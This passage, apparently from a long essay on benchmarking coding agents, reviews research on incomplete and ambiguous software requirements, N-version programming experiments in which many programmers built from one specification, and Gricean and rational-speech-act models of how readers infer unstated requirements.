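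*Unknown Knowns* (2011) lists four reasons a customer may not share what they know. They may withhold it on purpose, not realize that it matters, try to explain it but not find the words, or not know that they know it. Asking can recover a fact that the customer thought unimportant. It helps less with knowledge that the customer can't put into words, which an analyst may have to learn by watching them work. Some wishes emerge only after people see a program. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) observes that a user who tries an early prototype will usually think of all sorts of new things for it to do.

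Ambiguity can help bring out tacit knowledge. In *Ambiguity and tacit knowledge in requirements elicitation interviews*, Ferrari and Gnesi (2016) studied simulated interviews between a requirements analyst and customers who wanted new software products. They expected ambiguity to be an obstacle but found that it often helped. Suppose a customer says that the program should send the weekly report "to the manager". The analyst asks which manager, and the customer explains that regional managers may see only their own region's figures. The request omitted that restriction, and the analyst discovered it by asking about the unclear word. If the customer had said "send the report to the regional manager", the analyst might not have learned of it.

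This works only if someone notices the ambiguity. A later study, *Interview review* (Ferrari and Gnesi, 2018), found that reviewing an interview exposed a considerable number of ambiguities that had gone undetected during the conversation. An analyst who missed one then can still ask the customer about it later.

### Complete for whom, and for what

The Zave and Jackson condition also suggests that a text T is complete for a purpose R and a reader with knowledge K if R follows from K and T together. A text that is complete for a colleague can therefore be incomplete for a newcomer, who knows less. It can also become incomplete without any edits if the customer starts to want something more.

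Easterbrook's example is a door that should admit only authorized people. Under the machine specification, the computer unlocks the door when someone enters a valid password. This is enough in an office where staff remember their passwords and keep them secret, but in a care home where residents share passwords because they can't remember them, the same program lets in unauthorized people. The specification's completeness can therefore be judged only for a particular building.

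The purpose also sets limits on completeness. In *Scope Determined (D) Versus Scope Determining (G) Requirements*, Berry, Lucena and colleagues separate requirements that a system's scope already determines from requirements that determine the scope. For example, a function that removes repeated values from any list must handle an empty list, but recognizing "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" as the same customer would enlarge its scope. A careful reader might fill in a missing requirement of the first kind, but a reader who guesses at a larger scope will usually build something nobody asked for. The YAML tests in CooperBench enlarged the scope in this way.

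Checking the text alone is a poor way to find omissions, because completeness depends on things outside the text. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), an off-the-shelf language model was highly unreliable at spotting completeness defects in requirements and missed every unnecessary requirement. Better models may do better, but even a perfect reader can't tell that a requirement is missing or unnecessary without some idea of what the customer wants.

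Easterbrook argues that analysis can reduce the risk from missed requirements but never eliminate it, and that perfecting a specification may cost more than it saves. A detailed formal specification may be worth the expense for a large safety-critical system but a waste of money for many others. The author of an incomplete specification may therefore have sensibly relied on later conversation to fill the gaps.

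### Kinds of ambiguity

Even a text that mentions everything relevant can mislead if readers interpret its words differently. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) is a handbook on how this happens and draws on both contract drafting and linguistics. *Ambiguity in NL Requirements Documents* (Berry, 2007) explains that software requirements resemble contracts and statutes because all three use natural language and have to anticipate every contingency. The table gives an example of each main kind of ambiguity covered in this work.

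| Kind | Requirement | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical: a word has several meanings | "Email the report biweekly." | Twice a week | Every two weeks |
| Syntactic: the grammar allows several structures | "Delete inactive users and guests." | Delete all guests | Delete only inactive guests |
| Semantic: the structure is clear but the logic is not | "Every branch reports to a manager." | One manager for all branches | Possibly a different manager for each |
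| Pragmatic: the meaning depends on context | "Compare the new file with the old file, then archive it." | Archive the new file | Archive the old file |
| Vagueness: a word has no sharp boundary | "The search must be fast." | Under 0.2 seconds | Under 2 seconds |

Berry distinguishes vagueness from *generality*. "Sue is visiting her cousin" doesn't reveal whether the cousin is a man or a woman, but its meaning is clear. Similarly, "notify the customer" leaves open whether to use email or a text message. A general requirement can be underspecified without being ambiguous, so a search for confusing sentences will not find it. Berry adds *language errors*, in which a mistake in grammar or word choice gives readers a meaning the writer didn't intend. A misplaced "only" is a common example. "The system only emails managers" could mean that it emails nobody else, or that it never telephones them.

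These kinds of ambiguity create different risks for a builder who faces a hidden test. One program can often satisfy every likely reading of a vague requirement. For example, a search that takes 0.1 seconds satisfies both readings in the table. But no program can satisfy both readings of "biweekly", because a report sent twice a week breaks the rule of one every two weeks. The builder has to choose one, and noticing the ambiguity doesn't improve the chance of passing unless something else in the material favors one reading.

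Readers often miss ambiguity in requirements. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warn that customers and developers can disagree about what a requirement means without knowing it. Tjong, Hartley and Berry blame "subconscious disambiguation", in which a reader settles on one meaning at once and believes that the text has no other. Turning the text into a formal model doesn't necessarily help. Kamsties and Paech (2000), in *Taming Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, report that people rarely discover ambiguities while building one. The finished model may therefore be a precise version of the wrong reading.

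### Harmful and harmless ambiguity

Linguistic analysis finds many ambiguities that aren't worth fixing. "Delete cancelled orders and customers" has the same grammar as the sentence about guests, but few people would read it as an instruction to delete every customer. Chantree and colleagues therefore proposed in 2006 that tools should look for *nocuous* ambiguity, which different readers interpret differently, and ignore the *innocuous* kind. They focused on phrases joined by "and" or "or". Chantree's thesis, *Identifying nocuous ambiguity in natural language requirements* (2007), developed the idea further.

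Yang, de Roeck, Gervasi and colleagues (2010), in *Extending Nocuous Ambiguity for Anaphora in Natural Language Requirements*, extended the concept of nocuous ambiguity to pronouns and other expressions that refer back to something, such as the "it" in the sentence about archiving. They took ambiguous examples from a range of requirements documents and asked several people how they understood each one. They counted an ambiguity as harmless if the share of judges who chose the most popular reading reached a set threshold, and as nocuous otherwise. Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011), in *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, used the same idea in an automated method for flagging the harmful cases.

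Suppose ten judges read the sentence about archiving, and eight think that "it" means the old file. The ambiguity counts as harmless at an agreement threshold of 70% and harmful at one of 90%. The right threshold depends on the consequences of a misreading, so it can't be derived from grammar. Small panels are also unreliable near the threshold. If 80% of all readers share a reading, a panel of ten will contain fewer than eight of them about 32% of the time, and the sentence will then count as harmful at a threshold of 80%.

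The main strength of this approach is that it measures ambiguity by what readers do. Ambiguity then depends on who is reading as well as on the text, just as completeness depends on what a reader knows. But the approach needs caution when applied to hidden tests. A sentence that 80% of readers understand the same way may be clear enough for a project team, where the others will probably discover their mistake. If builders working alone split in the same proportions, a test based on the majority reading will fail one in five of them.

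The method also compares readers' interpretations with each other, not with the author's. If all the readers misread a requirement in the same way, as happened in the 30 attempts at the Textual task, the method would classify the ambiguity as harmless at any threshold.

### Why projects survive unclear requirements

There is little evidence that badly written requirements regularly ruin projects. De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, studied a complex system that had taken about 21 person-years to develop from a highly ambiguous requirements document. They measured the document's ambiguity with three tests, traced a selection of the project's main problems back to their causes, and found that ambiguity explained little of the trouble. Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues (2013) reached a similar conclusion in another empirical evaluation, *Requirement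 Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*.

*The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, a University of Waterloo thesis, studied ambiguities that remain after ordinary reading and review. Three specifications averaged one such ambiguity every 15.38 pages, with rates ranging from one every 3.33 pages to one every 56. Each project's chief requirements engineer then examined the ambiguities likely to have had the greatest impact. None had caused expensive damage, apparently because the engineers had subconsciously settled on a meaning.

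Tjong, Hartley and Berry warn about the same habit. People who know the project well are likely to settle silently on the same meaning, which does no harm, but an outsider may settle on a different one, which does. The thesis can't show how an outsider would have done, and the chief engineers were judging the damage in their own projects, so they may have been inclined to see little of it.

Experiments on single features of language also find small effects. Writers of requirements often learn to avoid the passive voice because a sentence like "the order is cancelled" leaves out who cancels it. In one controlled experiment, 15 university students each received seven requirements in either the active or the passive voice and drew a domain model, a diagram of the people and things involved and the links between them. The original study found that students who read passive sentences missed more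 of the links, but not more of the people or things. This is surprising if the passive causes problems by hiding who acts, because students should then miss more of the people too. Frattini and colleagues reanalyzed the results in *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024). *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024) combines the results of three such studies and concludes that the passive makes domain models slightly less complete.

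Research cited in *A Second Look* suggests why the effect isn't larger. It found the passive generally unproblematic because nearby text often supplies what the sentence leaves out. Frattini and colleagues conclude more broadly that a feature of a text is a defect worth fixing only if someone shows that it harms later work. In their later controlled experiment, the passive again mattered little, but pronouns with an unclear reference led participants to draw wrong links. A reader who has attached "it" to the wrong noun has no reason to check the surrounding text, as they might if they noticed that a sentence didn't name the actor.

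These findings don't show that programmers usually build the right thing the first time. The project studies measured serious problems, and a misunderstanding that two colleagues clear up in conversation doesn't cause one. Code based on the same misunderstanding would fail a hidden test. Experiments in which several programmers work separately from the same text are better evidence of how often first attempts diverge.

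A builder working alone can use only some of the ways that teams correct misreadings. The builder can still consult the existing code, its documentation and any visible tests, and a coding agent can often search these more thoroughly than a person would. The builder can also draw on general knowledge of programming, but not on knowledge of the particular customer and users or of what was said in meetings, unless someone wrote it down in the project.

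The greatest loss in the usual benchmark set-up is that the builder can't ask the client questions. Tjong, Hartley and Berry recommend asking the client about ambiguities in the client's document, and Ferrari and Gnesi's interviews show that the answer may bring out a requirement nobody had thought to mention. The builder also can't show a half-finished program to a user, or have the work reviewed by a colleague who read the instruction differently. By the time the hidden test exposes a misreading, the builder has finished and can't correct it.

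The people who wrote the reference solution often did have these opportunities. In an open-source project, someone reports a problem, and the developers may discuss it, revise a proposed change and settle its details before they accept it together with its tests. The tests then reflect decisions made during that discussion. If the benchmark gives the agent only the original report, it tests the agent on decisions that the agent never saw.

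## What happens when several human programmers build from one specification

A direct way to find out how much a specification settles is to have several people write programs from it separately and then compare the programs. Engineers began doing this in the 1970s to keep a mistake in any one program from doing harm. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs for the same job, the programs run side by side, and a voting program adopts the majority's answer. Experiments on this method provide much of the evidence on how far human programmers diverge when they work from the same specification.

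Programs written from the same specification can differ for three reasons. An *error* is code that doesn't do what the programmer meant, or that goes wrong in a case the programmer overlooked. For example, a loop meant to remove duplicates from a list might skip the last item. A *legitimate choice* settles something the specification leaves open, such as whether to return a new list or change the old one. A *misreading* is a wrong idea of what the author wants, from careless reading or unclear wording. A programmer might delete every copy of a repeated value when the author wanted to keep one. Any of these can lead to the same failing grade, so a researcher who wants to know the reason has to compare the code with the specification and work out what the programmer believed.

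### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and checks 15 conditions, such as whether three consecutive points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 true-or-false values, and a run counted as a failure if any value was wrong.

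Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification because an earlier experiment with the same problem had run into unexpected ambiguities. Their version assigns a point on the border between two quadrants to the lower-numbered one. It supplies a function that compares decimal numbers to six significant digits. It also lets programmers measure angles clockwise or counterclockwise, so neither interpretation is an error. The students received 15 inputs with the correct outputs, could consult any reference book, and could ask questions by e-mail. If a question exposed a general flaw in the text, every student received the answer.

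Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes everywhere. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program, called the "gold" program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. People working separately can therefore agree almost completely, at least on a small problem with a carefully corrected specification, worked examples and someone to answer questions.

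The rare failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, about 127 such inputs would be expected, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyzes the data. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, which makes a common teacher an unlikely explanation.

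One shared fault concerned the angle formed by three points on a straight line. The end points can lie on opposite sides of the vertex or on the same side, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. This is clearly an error, because the specification requires the angle and geometry determines its value in both cases.

Another shared fault is harder to attribute to either the programmers or the specification. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can when values are rounded. To six digits, a straight angle is 3.14159 radians and an angle 0.0005 smaller is 3.14109, but both cosines are −1.00000. Knight and Leveson blame a poor understanding of numerical analysis and believe that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity or omission in the specification. The specification does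 state the condition in terms of the angle, which supports their view. But it never warns that using cosines instead matters, and a programmer who did so could still obey its instruction to make every comparison with the supplied function.

### Why separate builders fail together

People can fail on the same input without copying each other or misreading the same sentence. Eckhardt and Lee had explained this in 1985 with a model in which some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on the input x. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on a random input is the average of θ²:

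E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E means the average over inputs, and the variance, Var(θ), measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. If programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, half of all programmers get those wrong, and nobody gets the others wrong. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. With independent failures, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. They actually fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs, which is 100 times as often.

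Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, examined the code of the 27 programs and found that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in reasoning. Others had made apparently different mistakes, in different parts of the solution, that still caused failures on the same special inputs.

The structure of the task also makes joint failures more common. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) calls the missile problem something of a worst case. Many of its conditions hold if at least one group of points meets a test, so a mistake about one group is hidden whenever another group meets the test. Unrelated mistakes then tend to show up on the same inputs, those where no other group hides them. The tenfold excess of joint failures therefore doesn't measure how often people think alike.

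Agreement between programs is still evidence that they are correct, though weaker evidence than if they failed independently. When three of the 27 programs vote, a majority of them fail on about 0.004% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for a single program. If failures were independent, a majority would fail on roughly 0.0001%. Agreement is least informative when few answers are possible, since two programs that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer.

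If most of a benchmark author's panel of builders fail the same hidden test, the test may be unfair, or its input may be hard. If all the builders agree with the expected answer, they may share a mistake with the person who wrote it. In the missile experiment, the majority was always right by the gold program's standard, because no more than eight programs ever failed on the same input. That result depended on a specification from which someone had already removed the ambiguities.

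The pattern also appears in programs written by AI. In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents, which produced 69 programs in three programming languages from the original specification. *Reliability via N-version programming?* reports that if the Rust versions that passed the acceptance test had failed independently, they would have had about six joint failures in a million inputs, but they had 424. The Python versions also had 424 and the Pascal versions 426. These similar totals suggest that the same inputs caused failures in all three languages. The cause could be a shared error, a shared misreading or a fault in the reference program.

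### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped pioneer N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began. They called the programming casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small, and said that their own experiments had produced different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs were far more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The programs in one of those experiments had an average failure rate of 27%, although Knight and Leveson concede that the inputs may have been unusually difficult. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had ever tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested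 a new set of programs for independence and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

The reply is convincing about quality but less convincing about what counts as failing together. One critic objected that a vote produces a wrong result only if several programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson respond that a system without a working majority has also failed, which is true for an aircraft that needs an answer. But joint failures include cases where programs give different wrong answers, so counting them overstates how often builders share a mistaken belief.

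The missile specification was six pages long, while the one for the UCLA critics' later flight-control experiment was 64. Knight and Leveson argue that the second was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures. The UCLA researchers had themselves noticed that programmers generally implemented a diagram by following it from top to bottom. A detailed specification can therefore produce similar programs by making the programmers' choices for them, and their agreement is then weak evidence of what they would have inferred from a shorter one.

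The UCLA system repaired a failed program by giving it values from the others, which works only if all the programs store the same values. Although the specification ran to 64 pages, it did not forbid programmers from adding variables of their own. Some did, and the programs disagreed. The researchers then proposed a rule against such "underground variables".

### Faults that began in the text

Other experiments started with less polished specifications. Bishop reports that in most of the early ones, a significant share of the faults were similar across versions, mainly because of the specification. In one of these studies, Kelly and Avizienis at UCLA tried to reduce the problem in 1983 by using three specifications, one in English, one in a structured design notation and one in a formal language. Knight and Leveson mention 21 related faults among the eighteen resulting programs, and point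 out that one person had written all three specifications, so the same misconception could have entered each of them. Voting helped little, lowering the average failure rate from 27% for one program to 20% for three.

Faults that come from the specification are hard to remove by testing, as a German experiment on software for shutting down a nuclear reactor shows. Researchers found 104 faults, of which 12 came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of them came from the specification. Testing had removed about nine in ten of the other faults but only two of the 12 specification faults. This is what one would expect if programmers test their work against their own understanding of the task, because they would notice a slip in the code but not their own misreading of the specification.

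In the Project on Diverse Software, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each built a simple reactor protection system. When the researchers compared the finished programs, they found no design faults and traced every fault to an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. The teams had often filled the gaps differently, so five faults appeared in only one program each and two appeared in a pair of programs. A later check found another fault in all the supposedly perfect programs, which had needed to produce a wrong answer to pass an incorrect acceptance test.

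### Twenty navigation programs

The largest of these studies used a harder problem. In 1985, NASA had student teams at four universities write 20 programs that calculate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have failed. The sensors sit in pairs on four faces of a pyramid-like mount. Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues reported the main results in 1991 in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, and others on the project analyzed the faults separately.

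Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, separated the faults they could trace directly to the English specification from those that arose in design or coding. Fewer than one in five faults occurred in more than one program, but some of these were very widespread.

The most common fault came from an unclear passage about sensors that had already failed before the program started. The specification's author wanted certain values calculated for these sensors too, but 15 of the 20 programs left them out, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong behavior. Vouk and McAllister attribute the fault to unclear wording, possibly an ambiguity, combined with the programmers' limited knowledge of navigation systems.

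A second widespread fault, unlike the first, violated an explicit instruction. The specification told programmers to use only 12 bits of each sensor reading, but 11 of the 20 programs failed to do so for some or all inputs. Checking the code against the specification would have caught the mistake. Vouk and McAllister couldn't say whether the teams had misunderstood the instruction or coded it wrongly.

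Someone who saw only the test results would know that 15 programs failed one group of tests and 11 failed another, but not that the specification was unclear in one case and explicit in the other.

The other widespread faults also had mixed causes. Six programs divided by zero when every sensor had failed, a case their builders apparently hadn't thought about. Vouk and McAllister suspect that communication problems between the specification's writers and the programmers contributed to many faults that looked like coding mistakes. Counting contributory causes as well as main ones, they link 11 of the shared faults to communication, 14 to gaps in knowledge and 14 to incomplete analysis. The groups overlap because they often couldn't settle on one cause. They also had to correct a fault in the gold program before finishing the tests.

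Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments*, came closer to separating misreadings from slips. They distinguished a *conceptual error*, a misconception about how the program should behave, from the faulty logic that results from it. One misconception concerned the checks between faces. Four faces form six pairs, and a program flags a pair if its readings disagree. Five teams' programs mishandled four flagged pairs, generally because the teams assumed that this would never happen. One of these programs failed in only three of the 15 ways that four pairs can be flagged, while another failed in all of them. One team could therefore pass a few hidden tests that another team with the same false belief would fail. However, Walker and Caglayan inferred the misconceptions from the code, and several entries in their list describe what programmers "apparently assumed".

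Some differences don't fit any of the three categories. Vouk and McAllister observed that developers readily depart from a written specification if they think they have found a valid generalization or think part of it is illogical. These developers have read the text correctly and written the code they meant to write, but they are trying to serve the author's purpose better than the text does.

### What programmers asked

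The NASA programmers could ask questions about the specification, within limits. *A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Knight, 1986) gives the draft rules. Programmers would send every question by e-mail, and the experimenters would review it, answer it, and record the exchange. If a question revealed a flaw in the specification, the experimenters would send the correction to all the teams. This procedure kept the teams from influencing each other and ensured that everyone worked from the same text.

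According to Bishop, the teams asked about 150 questions each on average, or around 3,000 in total. In a later flight-control experiment with a more carefully managed specification, the average was 11. The tasks and people differed, so the comparison is rough, but the original specification seems to have left a great deal unsettled.

Even though the teams could ask questions, fifteen programs still left out the values for failed sensors. Vouk and McAllister also list confusion over the experimenters' replies among the causes of faults. After the teams had finished, the researchers added all the clarifications to the specification and gave the programs to new programmers for further testing and repair. More than 900,000 later test runs revealed no new faults from the specification, but did reveal subtle design faults.

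### The same task with a corrected text

In 2002, 34 student teams in Hong Kong built the navigation program again from a mature version of the specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk compared the results with NASA's in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. The comparison is close to a before-and-after test of the specification, although the team size, the programming language and the students' training also changed.

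The teams' work exposed few faults in the specification, and the omission that had affected 15 NASA programs is not on the list of shared faults. A misplaced call to a voting routine, which Cai and colleagues link to ambiguous or wrong statements in the early specification, also disappeared. Division by zero disappeared too, but Cai and colleagues suggest that was because students had learned to guard against it.

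Other mistakes returned. Four teams failed to reduce the sensor readings to 12 bits, compared with 11 teams in the NASA experiment. The most common shared faults were in the display module, where 13 teams made the same kind of mistake in setting the display mode, even though the specification stated the display rules clearly. Cai and colleagues think programmers overlooked this part because it was easy. A fault is more likely to have come from the specification if it disappears when the text is made clearer, and from the programmers if it recurs. This comparison is better evidence than a researcher's judgment about a single program, but it requires a second group of programmers.

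One version also contained values that its programmers had hard-coded to suit a particular test case instead of calculating them. It passed the acceptance tests but later failed on 1,351 of 100,000 new inputs. Another version, with no reported shortcut of this kind, failed on 2,760. The researchers found the hard-coded values by reading the source code, and would have been more suspicious of the other team if they had looked only at failure counts.

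### When correct programs disagree

Two programs can give different answers even if neither programmer made a coding error or misread the specification. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson described this in 1989 as the *consistent comparison problem*. Computers round decimal numbers, so programs that add the same numbers in different orders can get slightly different results. In Python, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6.

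A small difference between two programs' numerical results is usually harmless, and a test can allow for it by accepting any answer within a small tolerance. The difference matters when a program uses the number to make a decision. Suppose a specification says to close a valve if the total of three measurements is greater than 0.6. If one program's total is slightly above 0.6 and the other's is not, the first closes the valve and the second leaves it open. Neither total is better than the other if the instruments are accurate only to two decimal places. A tolerance on the final output can't help, because "open" and "closed" are opposites.

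Rounding before the comparison doesn't remove the problem either. It makes 0.6 and 0.6000000000000001 equal, but two nearly equal results can still round to different numbers. If one program's result is just below 2.5 and another's is just above it, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3.

Bishop gives an example that doesn't involve arithmetic. When two trains approach a junction, a control system can stop either one and let the other pass. Both decisions are safe, but programs that control the same junction have to make the same one. Designers can make the programs vote at each important decision, but this adds constraints that the original task didn't need. Disagreement hardly matters in some other systems. If two missile programs get different results from a borderline radar reading, they will probably agree a few cycles later, when new data arrive.

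A hidden test compares one output with one expected answer and has no later cycle, so a builder whose result falls on the other side of a boundary fails. The NASA experiment's planners warned in their draft test plan that more than one value might be acceptable in many cases, and that it would be a mistake to count a program as failed in those cases. A test author can avoid the problem by keeping inputs away from such boundaries or by accepting every defensible result. Either way, the author must notice the boundary, which is difficult for someone who has seen only the reference solution's answer.

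### Four companies and one requirements document

Most of these builders were students, and they wrote technical programs with precisely defined outputs. *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering* (Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, 2009) studied commercial developers working on an ordinary business task. The researchers invited 81 Norwegian consultancies to bid for a web-based system that would track a research laboratory's studies. Thirty-five responded, and four of these independently built the complete system from the same requirements document. The researchers kept team size, developers' skill, technology and contact with the client as similar as they could.

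They measured reproducibility by dividing the average by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, so a higher number means the results were more alike. Prices of 90, 100, 100 and 110 would score about 12, while prices of 20, 60, 120 and 200, which have the same average, would score about 1.3.

| Reproducibility | Bids | Projects | Finished systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | | Time taken | Usability |
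| Medium | Planned development process | Contractor's costs | |
| Low | Price, planned schedule | Schedule overrun | Reliability, maintainability |

Before anyone wrote any code, companies that had read the same document thus disagreed about how much work it implied. The four finished systems were similarly easy to use but differed widely in reliability and in how easily other programmers could maintain them. Anda and colleagues had deliberately chosen companies with different prices, schedules and working methods, so the spread among the four may not be typical of the industry.

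Differences between the companies probably caused much of this variation. The outcomes matched what the researchers had expected from each company's bid, which would be surprising if most of the differences came from how each team happened to read the specification. Poor reliability suggests programming errors, and differences in maintainability largely reflect legitimate choices about internal design. But misreading the specification can also lead to bug reports, and the ratings don't separate these from reports caused by programming errors. The ratings also compare only the systems' overall qualities, so they don't show how often the four systems would have responded differently to the same unusual input.

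## How people and language models fill in what was not written

Unlike the navigation programmers, most builders who face a hidden test can't ask the author questions, but they still know more than the instruction states. If a customer asks for "a page that lists overdue invoices", few programmers need to be told that the page should show how much each customer owes. Inferences like this make the best case for the derivability assumption, because they mean an instruction can look badly incomplete and still be enough for a competent reader.

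### What silence implies

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how such inferences work in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He proposed that people in conversation try to cooperate, and he described how in a set of maxims. One of these, the maxim of *quantity*, is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. A listener who assumes that a speaker follows this maxim can learn something from what the speaker leaves out. "Some of the students passed" suggests that others failed, because a speaker who knew that everyone had passed would have said "all". Grice called such a suggestion an *implicature*. It isn't part of the sentence's literal meaning, since the speaker can add "in fact, all of them did" without contradiction.

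A reader can therefore infer an implicature even though the text does not entail it. Both halves of the maxim help a programmer interpret a specification. An author who wanted something unusual, such as a list in reverse order, would probably have mentioned it, so silence suggests the ordinary behavior. And if the author included "new" in "return a *new* list without duplicates", the word probably matters, and the program should leave the original list unchanged.

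The inference fails if the author didn't know that a detail mattered, or if the author and the reader disagree about what is ordinary.

### The duplicates instruction as a calculation

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this reasoning into arithmetic with what researchers now call the *rational speech act model*. It has three steps. The first imagines a literal listener, who knows what words mean but doesn't consider why the speaker chose them:

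L₀(r | w) = ⟦w⟧(r) / Σ ⟦w⟧(r′)

Here w is the message and r is a possible meaning. ⟦w⟧(r) is 1 if the message fits that meaning and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum covers all the possible meanings. The literal listener therefore divides belief equally among the meanings that fit. The second step describes a speaker who wants this listener to understand:

S(w | r) ∝ exp(α[log L₀(r | w) − D(w)])

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", D(w) is the effort of producing the message, and α measures how strongly the speaker prefers the most effective message. If effort costs nothing and α is 1, the speaker chooses each message in proportion to its chance of success with the literal listener. In the third step, a pragmatic listener works backward from the message to the meaning, using Bayes' rule:

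L₁(r | w) ∝ S(w | r) P(r)

P(r) is the prior, which is how likely the listener thought each meaning was before receiving the message.

Frank and Goodman tested the model with sets of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. If a speaker says "blue", the word literally fits two of them. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", so with equal priors the model gives the blue square a 60% chance of being the one meant. In an online experiment with 745 people, some chose words, others interpreted them, and a third group supplied the priors by guessing which object a speaker meant without knowing the word. The model's predictions closely matched people's judgments.

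The duplicates task works the same way. Suppose the author wants either to keep one copy of each value or to keep no copy of a repeated value, and can write either "remove duplicates" or "delete every value that occurs more than once". The short phrase fits both meanings, but the long one fits only the second.

| Step | Keep one copy | Keep no copy |
|---|---|---|
| Literal reader's belief after the short phrase | 1/2 | 1/2 |
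| Literal reader's belief after the long phrase | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that an author with this wish writes the short phrase | 1 | 1/3 |
| Chance that an author with this wish writes the long phrase | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic reader's belief after the short phrase | 3/4 | 1/4 |

An author who wants one copy kept can use only the short phrase, because the long one would be wrong. For an author who wants no copy kept, the short phrase succeeds half the time and the long one always does. If this author chooses each phrase in proportion to how often it succeeds, the probability of choosing the short one is ½ ÷ (½ + 1) = 1/3. A reader who sees the short phrase, and who initially considered both wishes equally likely, multiplies each author's probability of using it by ½. This gives ½ for wanting one copy kept and 1/6 for wanting none. The probability that the author wants one copy kept is therefore ½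 ÷ (½ + 1/6), or 75%.

This supports the common reading, [1, 2, 3], without relying on pandas or other conventions. The HumanEval+ problem also fits the model's prediction, since its author wanted no copy kept and wrote the longer description.

The result depends on the assumptions, however. If the effort of writing the long phrase halves its appeal, the 75% falls to 67%, and if the author is more careful (α = 2), it rises to 83%. The choice of phrases matters even more. Suppose the author could also have written "keep one copy of each value". Both authors are then equally likely to write the short phrase, and the probability returns to 50%. Linguists call this the *symmetry problem*. One answer is that few authors would think of the third phrase, because "remove duplicates" is already the normal way to ask for one copy. That is probably true, but then the reader is relying on that convention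 rather than on the maxim of quantity.

The calculation also assumes that the author chose words in order to be understood. In Yang and colleagues' blurred version of the problem, a language model chose the phrase "remove duplicate occurrences" because it was ambiguous. A reader who reasons as Grice described will favor keeping one copy and fail the tests. Experiments that remove information on purpose therefore make inference look less reliable than it is with cooperative authors.

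### When author and reader start from different assumptions

If a reader's prior probability for keeping one copy is p, reading the short phrase raises it to 3p / (1 + 2p). A programmer who starts at 90% ends at 96%. Someone who cleans survey data, where a repeated identity number often means both records are corrupt, might start at 10% and end at 25%. Both reasoned correctly from the same sentence, but they will write different programs.

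The author's expectations can widen the gap. In Frank and Goodman's version, the prior affects only the last step. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) describes a version where the literal listener also uses the prior, so the speaker's choice depends on what listeners are likely to assume. If an author wants no copy kept and believes that 90% of readers will take the short phrase that way, the short phrase seems almost as good as the long one, and the author uses it 47% of the time (0.9 ÷ 1.9).

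Now suppose that the reader thinks 90% of authors want one copy kept, and assumes that authors know this. The reader then expects an author who wanted no copy to see that the short phrase usually fails, and so to use it only 9% of the time. On seeing the phrase, the reader is 99% confident that one copy should stay. The reader's only mistake is believing that the author shares the same prior. The text can't confirm that belief, so a reader's confidence is poor evidence that a requirement was derivable.

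In "Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication" (2020), Yewen Pu and colleagues built the model into a program synthesizer, a tool that writes programs from examples. Among the programs that fitted a user's examples, it favored the ones a helpful user would have chosen those examples to convey. People communicated patterns on a grid more effectively to this synthesizer than to one that took examples literally. Today's language models learn their habits of inference during training and don't perform this calculation explicitly.

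### Names, existing code and examples

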